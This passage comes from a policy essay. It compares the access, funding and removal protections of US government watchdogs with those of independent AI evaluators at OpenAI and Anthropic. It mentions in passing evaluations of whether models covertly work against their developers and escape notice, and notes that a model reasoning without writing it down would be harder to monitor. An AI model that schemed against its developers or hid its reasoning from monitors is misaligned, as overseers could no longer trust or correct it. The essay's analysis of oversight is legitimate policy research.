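Dodaro welcomed the presumption of cooperation but worried that agencies would read "core" activities broadly, as they had read "intelligence" before. His worry was justified in at least one case. Under a CIA regulation quoted by McClanahan (2020), the CIA withholds restricted information from GAO even when GAO requests it on behalf of an intelligence committee. The CIA instead sends the information directly to the committee, which receives it without an auditor to examine it.

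The directive leaves GAO more to investigate than the "basically nothing" that McClanahan concluded. Dodaro told Congress in 2018 that the situation was somewhat better than before 2010, and that GAO had managed to examine facilities and contract management. FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) described a revived role for GAO after the directive. But Dodaro also kept asking for help, saying in 2020 that the situation had not changed since the year before and that Congress could give the agencies better direction.

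There is no sign that the rules have changed since. A list of directives kept by FAS still dated ICD 114 to 2011 in July 2026. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directives* still included it in April 2026, with a notice that intelligence policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". The Director could therefore propose a stricter version without new legislation, though the law would normally require 60 days' notice to Congress.

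### Stopping an inspector general

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they oversee, but some agency heads can stop their work. Kaiser told the 2008 hearing that the heads of six or seven departments and agencies, mostly in the intelligence community, could prohibit an inspector general's audit or investigation. An agency head who does this has to give Congress the reasons, which in the CIA's case go to the intelligence committees.

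The Attorney General's power to stop inquiries by the Justice Department's inspector general is typical. It covers inquiries that need sensitive information about matters such as undercover operations, confidential sources or counterintelligence. The Attorney General must decide that stopping the inquiry is necessary to prevent disclosure of that information or significant harm to national interests, and must explain why to the inspector general in writing. The inspector general then sends the explanation to Congress.

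This is a large exception to an inspector general's independence, but it exposes a refusal to people who can question it. An agency head who wants to avoid those questions has reason to use less formal methods. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, opened an inquiry into the work of his inspector general, and in 2008 he announced an ombudsman to oversee that work. Kaiser pointed out that Hayden already had the authority to stop investigations. An agency head must explain any use of that authority, but does not have to explain pressure that stops short of using it.

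### The FBI's records, 2010 to 2016

The FBI found another way to withhold material from the Justice Department's inspector general. The Inspector General Act gave him access to "all records" of the department, which includes the FBI. Until 2010 the FBI let his office see grand jury material, wiretap information and consumer credit reports. Its lawyers then decided that the separate laws protecting these records limited what it could give him. Much of this material was not classified, but the dispute, like the one over GAO, was about whether a general right of access overrides a more specific law on secrecy.

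FBI lawyers began screening files before handing them over, which delayed reviews. The Attorney General or the deputy could authorise access for a particular review, and did so. Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, objected that he now needed permission from the people he was supposed to oversee. He argued that if the department wanted to keep something from him, the Attorney General could use the formal power to stop an inquiry and explain the decision to Congress.

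In December 2014 Congress barred the department from spending money to deny Horowitz timely access, and he later reported to Congress that the FBI was failing to comply. But in July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had also written the 1988 opinion on GAO, largely sided with the FBI. It concluded that the secrecy laws allowed disclosure for many of the inspector general's reviews but not all of them, and that the words "all records" were too general to override the limits that remained.

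Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which gives inspectors general access regardless of any other law, unless that law expressly mentions them and limits their access. The Attorney General keeps the formal power to limit access because the law granting it mentions the inspector general. But government lawyers can no longer infer a limit from a statute that doesn't mention inspectors general. Congress could have given GAO similar wording in 2010. Settling the matter took six years even for an inspector general whose complaints had broad bipartisan support.

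### A nuclear safety board with one member

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a right to enter secret sites as well as see records. Congress created it in 1988 to give independent advice on safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The board can only make recommendations, which the department may reject but must answer publicly, so its influence depends on knowing what happens inside the plants. The original law required the Energy Secretary to cooperate fully and provide "ready access" to the facilities, people and information that the board considered necessary.

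In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which told its staff and contractors how to deal with the board. The order allowed them to withhold drafts and internal deliberations. It excluded many facilities that the department considered less hazardous, and it defined public safety as the safety of people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers. The board objected that its statute contained no such limits. The department had interpreted the statute for itself, much as the Justice Department had done with GAO's, rather than claiming a power to ignore it.

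Congress reacted faster this time. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, it required "prompt and unfettered access" and made clear that the board's concern with public safety includes employees and contractors. The board won the legal argument in about two years, and the department revised its order in 2020.

A provision of the same act later weakened the board. It stopped members from serving past the end of their terms in most cases, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explained. The board is meant to have five members and needs three for a quorum. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), the retirement of its chair, Joyce Connery, in January 2025 left only two. The Exchange Monitor reported that Thomas Summers, the acting chair, could have stayed on after his term expired that October if this had preserved a quorum, but the board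 already lacked one. His departure left Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

In April 2026, the newest item among the DNFSB's *Press Releases* was still the announcement of Summers's departure. By then the board had lacked a quorum for more than a year. The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, had warned that after a year the board could no longer issue formal recommendations, only nonbinding advice. The recommendations were never binding either, but the department had to respond to them publicly, whereas it can ignore informal advice without explanation.

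The technical staff can still inspect sites, and before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department. The board therefore still has access, but it has lost much of its ability to act on what it learns. This happened without the department having to refuse it anything. The President nominates the board's members and the Senate confirms them, so the board can't fill its own seats.

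### What a legal right adds

In all three disputes over access, the body that held the records, or a lawyer on its side, first decided what the law meant, and those with a legal right to the records could not simply take them. The inspector general and the safety board eventually won because Congress was willing to write clearer laws. GAO did less well, probably in part because the intelligence committees had their own reasons to keep it at a distance. The value of a legal right of access seems to depend largely on whether someone powerful is willing to enforce it.

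Even so, a legal right makes refusal more awkward. In 1988 the Justice Department had to explain why it disagreed with GAO's reading of the law. Because it put its reasons in writing, GAO could rebut them, and members of Congress could draft bills to overrule them more than twenty years later. ICD 114 also requires written reasons, and an Attorney General who stops an inspector general's inquiry must explain why to Congress. Government watchdogs can appeal to a committee, though it may do nothing. An AI company that declines to show an evaluator a file need not give a reason unless a contract or law requires one, and the evaluator has no such committee to appeal to.

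## Do fixed terms and Senate confirmation protect overseers from removal?

The nuclear safety board lost its members gradually, as they retired or their terms ran out. Since January 2025, President Trump has emptied other oversight posts much faster by dismissing the people who held them, even though the Senate had confirmed them and some had years left to serve.

### Three protections that are easy to confuse

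Senate confirmation lets the Senate reject a nominee who seems incompetent or too close to the President. Once an official is confirmed, the President does not need the Senate's consent to dismiss them.

A fixed term sets the date on which an official's appointment ends, but courts have generally not read it as a promise that the official will stay until then. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court ruled that the President could remove a federal prosecutor before his four-year term ended, because it treated the term as a limit on his service, not a guarantee.

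Of the three, only for-cause removal directly restricts dismissal, because it limits the President to reasons listed in law. The table compares two kinds of watchdog with the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, and the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC regulates business and does not oversee secret work, but it is included because the leading case on for-cause removal is about its members.

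| Official | Senate confirmation | Fixed term | Legal limit on dismissal by the President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general at the largest agencies | Yes | Generally none | 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons; the law does not restrict what the reasons may be |
| Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | Yes | Six years | None in the text of the law; a court is considering whether the law implies one |
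| FTC commissioners | Yes | Seven years | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance only, until the Supreme Court struck this rule down in June 2026 |
| Comptroller General | Yes | 15 years | The President has no power of dismissal; Congress removes |

### Inspectors general, 2020 to 2025

Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, received a whistleblower's complaint in 2019 about a phone call between Trump and the president of Ukraine. He judged it credible and urgent and told the congressional intelligence committees that it existed. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. On 3 April 2020 Trump notified the committees that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson and would remove him in 30 days, the notice required by law. But he put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Atkinson could do no more work during the month Congress had to object.

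Trump dismissed the State Department's inspector general, Steve Linick, the next month. Members of Congress asked for fuller reasons for the two dismissals, but Trump refused, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress therefore tightened the law in 2022. A President must now give a substantive rationale with detailed and case-specific reasons, and generally can't put the inspector general on leave during the notice period. The law still does not say which reasons are good enough, so a President could comply by explaining in detail that an inspector general's reports had embarrassed him.

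On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress notice. They included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, and each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive. Eight of them sued, including those from the Defense, State and Veterans Affairs departments, according to Law & Crime. Government lawyers replied that the President could remove inspectors general without cause and did not have to wait 30 days after telling Congress.

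On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, 2025). A court normally orders reinstatement at this stage only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Reyes noted that Trump could reinstate the plaintiffs, notify Congress and remove them again 30 days later (AM 920 The Answer, *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*). They had therefore lost 30 days of work, which she did not consider irreparable, even assuming the notice rule is constitutional (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, as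 ongoing.

Her reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, and it exposes a weakness in the 2022 law. The law guarantees an inspector general so little time that a court may not think it worth an injunction, so a President can skip the notice with little consequence. The lawsuit also focused on harm to the inspectors general when it should have focused on harm to Congress. Congress wrote the rule so that it would learn why a watchdog was leaving while there was still time to ask about the watchdog's work, and it lost that opportunity with 17 inspectors general in one day.

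### Who takes over

When an inspector general leaves, an acting inspector general, often a career deputy, runs the office. The Senate has not confirmed the acting inspector general for the post, the appointment has no guaranteed length, and the President can end it by choosing someone else. An acting inspector general who wants the permanent job also has a conflict of interest, because officials in the audited agency may influence who gets it.

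These pressures have affected at least one office. In 2014 a Senate subcommittee reported that Charles Edwards, the acting inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security from 2011 to 2013, had altered or delayed reports to accommodate senior officials in the department. One case cannot show that acting inspectors general usually do worse than confirmed ones. Counting reports would not show it either, because an acting inspector general may publish audits that a predecessor had nearly finished, and a count would miss any softening of their findings. A fair comparison would also have to account for which agencies have vacancies, because a President may be slower to fill the post at an agency where he expects trouble.

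### The privacy board

The PCLOB reviews whether the government's surveillance and counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Much of what it reviews is classified, so the public depends on its members to examine programmes that few outsiders can see. Congress created it after a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission. Its members serve six-year terms and may stay for up to a year after their term expires, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

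On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed board members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The White House also dismissed the third Democratic member, Sharon Bradford Franklin. That left one active member, the Republican appointee Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. One member is too few for a quorum.

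LeBlanc and Felten sued, and on 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton declared their dismissals void. The law did not expressly protect them from removal, but he concluded that Congress had meant to, because it had designed a nonpartisan body of experts to watch the executive branch. If the President could dismiss members at will, Walton wrote, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). His injunction barred the defendants other than the President from treating the two men as dismissed (Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned*, 2025).

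The victory lasted less than six weeks. On 1 July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order while it considered the government's appeal. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) explains why the government was likely to win:

1. The board belongs to the executive branch and its members report to nobody except the President. Officials of this kind normally serve at his pleasure.
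2. If Congress wants to restrict the President's power to remove them, it must do so in very clear language. The board's statute contains no such language.
3. Courts have occasionally read an unwritten restriction into a statute, but only for bodies that decide legal cases and so need complete freedom from interference. The board analyses what agencies do and gives advice.

The last step is awkward for overseers because it treats a board's lack of power as a reason to make its members easier to dismiss. Yet a board that can only investigate and advise has less power than a tribunal, so a President gives up less by leaving it alone.

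LeBlanc and Felten also warned that the board could not do its work without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025) and had still kept the removed officials out of office during their lawsuits. The Supreme Court compared the harm to the government when a removed official keeps exercising executive power with the harm to an official who can't perform her duties. This comparison leaves out much of what is at stake for a watchdog, since an idle privacy board most harms the people whose communications the government may be collecting.

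The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a related case. A lawyer for the two men argued the appeal on 17 November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the lawyer pointed out that Congress had moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. The original 2004 law said that members served at the pleasure of the President, and Congress dropped those words in 2007. The deletion is good evidence that Congress wanted to change something, but it does not provide the clear words restricting removal that the judges who suspended Walton's order asked for.

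The July 2025 suspension is the latest ruling. LeBlanc could have served until 2028, so the litigation has already taken nearly two years of the time he had left. Even if he wins, he may have little time to do the job.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

FTC commissioners had the explicit protection from removal that PCLOB members lacked. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim any of the three grounds that the law required. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members did not exercise the President's power.

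On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one President, who cannot carry out the laws alone and must be able to remove the officials who help him if he is to be responsible for what they do. The modern FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies under some 80 statutes. Roberts considered this plainly executive work, so he concluded that the limit on removal was unconstitutional.

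The decision soon affected other officials. The next day, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case by a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on federal employees' disputes with their agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. On 19 October it also declined to hear Gwynne Wilcox's challenge to her removal from the National Labor Relations Board. She had argued that her board was different because its members work much like appeal judges, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*. The Federal Reserve is so far the main exception. In a separate case on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history.

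It is less certain what *Slaughter* means for a body that only investigates and reports. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it left standing the part of the 1935 decision that said an agency with no executive power at all need not be subject to removal at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The FTC had too much power to keep the for-cause protection in its statute. The PCLOB's statute has no such protection, but the board does not execute mandates against private parties, so if Congress added the protection, there would be a respectable argument that *Slaughter* did not forbid it.

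Courts may not draw the line there. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, so it is more like a watchdog than a regulator. *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge cited *Slaughter* in rejecting a lawsuit by a dismissed member of the board. The member had alleged racial discrimination, so the case was not a clean test of whether investigation counts as executive power.

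Before *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court allowed some protection from removal for "inferior officers", who work under another official's supervision, if they had limited duties and made no policy. Inspectors general fit that description fairly well, since they work under the general supervision of an agency head and can't order the agency to do anything. *Slaughter* did not settle whether this exception survives. The Congressional Research Service thinks the decision raises doubts about whether Congress may even set procedures for removing such officers, which could threaten the 30-day notice rule.

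The Service also lists steps Congress could still take, such as requiring a quorum before a commission can act. The Senate could then refuse to confirm a President's appointees, which would stop him from running the commission with them. This might work for a regulator, because a President usually wants a regulator to act. It would protect an overseer poorly, since a President who dislikes oversight may be happy with a board that can't meet. The privacy board and the nuclear safety board both have quorum rules, and in both cases the rule stopped the board from acting.

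### The case for letting the President dismiss watchdogs

Voters elect the President but not inspectors general or board members. If such an official wastes money, pursues a vendetta or does bad work, voters can hold someone responsible only if the President had the power to act. Roberts argued that Congress may not saddle the President "with those with whom he cannot work". He also quoted James Madison's description of a chain in which every official depends on the President and the President depends on the public.

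Roberts added that officials who escape the President's control often become subservient to Congress instead. GAO's budget troubles show that he has a point.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with two colleagues, called the decision "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Constitution has no clause about removal, and she thought early American opinion on the subject was far more divided than Roberts allowed. In her view, the President must see that the laws are carried out, including laws governing whom he may dismiss.

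This dispute concerns officials in general, but a narrower reply about watchdogs seems stronger. Voters can hold a President accountable only if they know what the government is doing, and when a programme is secret, they may know only what an overseer can tell them. Dismissing the overseer doesn't make the President more accountable for the programme, because the public loses one of its few ways to find out whether it went wrong. The argument from accountability is also weaker when the official has no power to command. Companies have to obey an FTC rule even if the President opposes it, whereas a President who thinks an inspector general's report is mistaken can say so and ignore it.

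The reply does not justify giving a watchdog complete security. A bad investigation can ruin a career even if it leads to no order, and an inspector general who does no work is as useless as one who is afraid to report. But a for-cause rule already permits dismissal for neglect of duty or malfeasance. It forbids dismissal over "changing priorities", and it is hard to see why the duty to look for waste and abuse should vary with a President's priorities.

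Dismissal at will also affects how independent an overseer appears, including to foreign governments. The European Commission allows companies to send personal data to the United States partly because it understood that FTC commissioners were protected from arbitrary dismissal. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, asked the Commission to examine whether *Slaughter* had undermined that arrangement, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. The concern did not depend on proof that the FTC had changed any decision.

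### Why GAO's place in Congress may matter

*Slaughter* is about officials who exercise the President's power. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as long as it does not impose them on the President (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Most of GAO's work fits that description, so the rule that only Congress can remove the Comptroller General looks safer than any protection for a watchdog inside the executive branch. GAO can now also use *Bowsher v. Synar*, which took away its role in budget cuts, as a good answer to any claim that the President can dismiss its head.

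The case for protecting the Comptroller General from dismissal is weakest where GAO does more than report. Under *Slaughter*, suing on behalf of the United States is executive work, and the Comptroller General may sue to make the administration release money. An opponent could argue that an official with this power must answer to the President. A court that agreed might strike down only the power to sue and leave the protection from dismissal in place, much as the Supreme Court struck down only the budget powers in *Bowsher*.

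A dispute over the US Copyright Office may show how much an agency's place in government protects its head from removal. The office is part of the Library of Congress, but the Trump administration has asked the appeals court in Washington to let it remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, while her challenge continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. A defeat for Perlmutter would not necessarily put the Comptroller General's job at risk, because the Copyright Office issues regulations that bind the public and GAO does not.

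### JASON, which had none of these protections

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors with security clearances, who have advised the US government on defence and other technical problems since 1960. No statute established it, and the Senate did not confirm its members. The Pentagon paid for JASON's studies through a contract with MITRE, a nonprofit that manages research for the government, and other agencies used the same contract to commission studies.

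In March 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then headed by Michael Griffin, decided not to continue the contract. The Pentagon said its requirements had changed and the decision made economic sense. It did not have to notify Congress 30 days ahead or give detailed reasons, and JASON's members held no office to which a court could restore them. An agency tired of critical advice could have given the same explanation. That doesn't prove the Pentagon had this motive, but no rule required it to disclose enough for outsiders to judge.

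Yet JASON survived, because within weeks the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, arranged to take over the contract. The agency was already a customer and valued JASON's work. By contrast, the dismissed inspectors general couldn't get their jobs back, even though a judge agreed that the President had broken the law. Having several customers helps protect an overseer that works by contract, although in this case JASON also reviewed the work of the agency that saved it.

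## Who pays, chooses and admits AI evaluators?

When the Pentagon dropped JASON, another government customer took over the contract. An AI evaluator that loses a funder can similarly find another, but if a developer withdraws access, no one else can provide it. Only OpenAI can let someone examine an unreleased OpenAI model, and only Anthropic can let someone into Anthropic's internal systems.

### Donors, fees and investors

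Congress funds GAO, while AI evaluators get their money from donors, fees paid by AI companies, governments and, in a few cases, investors who expect a return.

METR runs mostly on donations. It lists foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences as supporters, along with individuals, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

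Refusing this money has not stopped METR from growing. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single group of donors. That is more than all the contributions METR reported for the year, so some of the money presumably arrived later. Still, an evaluator can evidently raise a lot of money without asking the companies for it, at least while many people are alarmed about AI.

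Donors have preferences too, and someone who gives to METR because they fear an AI catastrophe might lose interest after several reassuring reports. But METR has many donors, and none of them controls what it can examine.

AI companies give METR free tokens, and in the past they also gave it compute credits. METR disclosed in one report that this free access and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* noted. More money would solve only part of the problem, because METR could use donations to pay for models that are on sale to the public, but not for access to models that companies have not released.

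Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, because it thinks evaluation should develop into an ordinary industry whose members earn a living from it. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the outcome of Apollo's work, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations whose models Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules prevent a company from paying for a favourable result, though it can still hire a different evaluator if it dislikes Apollo's findings.

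Apollo has sources of money besides fees. It began with philanthropic funding, including a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and had raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. Philanthropy would still pay for some of its research and policy work. Apollo Research (2026) also described a new product arm, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents and gives priority to companies at the frontier of building or using them. A company whose models Apollo tests could therefore also be a promising customer for its software. Apollo has tried to protect its mission by reserving board seats for directors independent of Apollo and its funders. The first went to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

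Accenture has the most obvious commercial conflict. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic is paying for it directly. It said the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a large business built around Anthropic's products. When announcing the two companies' joint business group, Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on its Claude models.

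A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. The evaluation fee may well be the smaller part of the problem, because a damning report on Claude by Faculty could hurt the sales of Faculty's parent company even if a charity paid for the evaluation.

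### Choosing the evaluator and its questions

A federal agency can't replace GAO with a more lenient auditor or decide what GAO examines. An AI company chooses its evaluator, agrees the scope of the work and can decline to have another evaluation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Even an evaluator that charges nothing has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

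OpenAI's first programme for embedded evaluators shows how much a company can decide before the evaluators start work. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders employee-like access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on the terms that the blogger thezvi quoted and discussed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

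| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success | One training run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
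| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development | Six weeks; both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Within its one training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. thezvi pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A company can protect itself by limiting what evaluators examine, without interfering in their findings. METR could report honestly on the run it was shown while a worse problem in another run went unexamined.

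OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A narrow question may also get a better answer than a broad one when six people have four months. But the evaluators could lose the chance of deeper access later. METR's second assessment and Transluce's follow-up both depend on OpenAI's agreement, and each organisation will write its first report before that agreement is certain.

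Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an overseer's, since its findings go mainly to the people whose work it examines. thezvi also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. If the report is right, the refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an evaluator's owners could still gain a great deal by pleasing a company that might buy it.

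The company also controls the schedule. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's abilities in biology. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. GAO, by contrast, sets its deadlines with Congress, and an agency can delay its work but not set its schedule.

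Kokotajlo explained the rush by saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He sits on Apollo's board, so he is not a disinterested observer, but evaluators do seem to have little they could threaten. An evaluator can refuse to take part, but that leaves the public with no outside report, and the company can then ask someone less demanding. Refusal would hurt a company more if it had publicly promised to use that particular evaluator, or if all the credible evaluators insisted on the same terms.

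### What METR can see at Anthropic

GAO can demand an agency's records by law, but METR had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's. It is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Since October 2026, its six embedded staff have had internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. This encouragement could be as valuable as the tools, because employees might mention documents that the evaluators wouldn't have known to request.

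Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR. Withholding customer data is the easiest to defend, since customers did not agree to let METR read their conversations, although those conversations may contain some of the best evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Legal privilege covers confidential communications with lawyers, so if a company has its lawyers investigate an incident, METR could be denied some of the most candid analysis of what went wrong. Architecture is the design of the model itself, which is valuable to competitors but can also affect safety. A design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make the model harder to monitor, and METR might not learn that Anthropic had adopted it.

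There is no evidence that Anthropic set these limits to hide a problem, and GAO's right of access also has exceptions. But Congress wrote those exceptions into law and would have to amend it to add more. Anthropic and METR can change the limits in their agreement whenever they renegotiate, and METR has less bargaining power.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but Anthropic can apparently send its evaluators away if the relationship deteriorates, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

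OpenAI's evaluators will see less. Boise State Public Radio quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of them would have access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, though they can ask it to approve more people. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). That promise is useful but difficult to enforce, because Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's reasons for withholding information without seeing the information itself.

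Employees may be reluctant to talk even where the rules allow it. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to third parties. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct. An employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question can't be sure either, and may stay silent to be safe.

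### Government institutes

The British and American governments' AI evaluators depend on companies for access to models, though not for money. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Neither has a statutory right of access like GAO's, so both test unreleased models by agreement with the companies that own them. In August 2024, the American institute signed its first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which provided for access to major new models before and after release.

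The companies treat these government institutes much as they treat private evaluators. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked AI companies to say who had tested their models before release. In its answer, published in the nonprofit's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "granted early access" to versions of its o3 model to the US and UK institutes and to three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

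Little had changed by late 2026. NPR reported, just after the White House accord in September, that no law required AI companies to undergo third-party evaluation. The accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and the companies choose which one. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

A government institute can have more leverage than a nonprofit, because a company that wants government contracts, or wants to avoid new regulation, will hesitate to shut out the government's own testers. This leverage depends on politics and is strongest when ministers or officials care about AI safety and are willing to protest. An institute whose government has lost interest would have little more leverage than METR.

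### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers who study AI models have no agreement with the companies. They use the same products as everyone else, under terms of service that often forbid tests that would expose a safety problem, such as trying to get a model to give dangerous instructions. A company that detects such a test may be unable to tell the researcher from an attacker and may suspend the researcher's account, whereas no agency can lawfully deny GAO access for looking for weaknesses.

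Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter in support. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone who follows certain rules. The proposal had two parts:

1. **Legal safe harbour.** The company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing the flaws they find.
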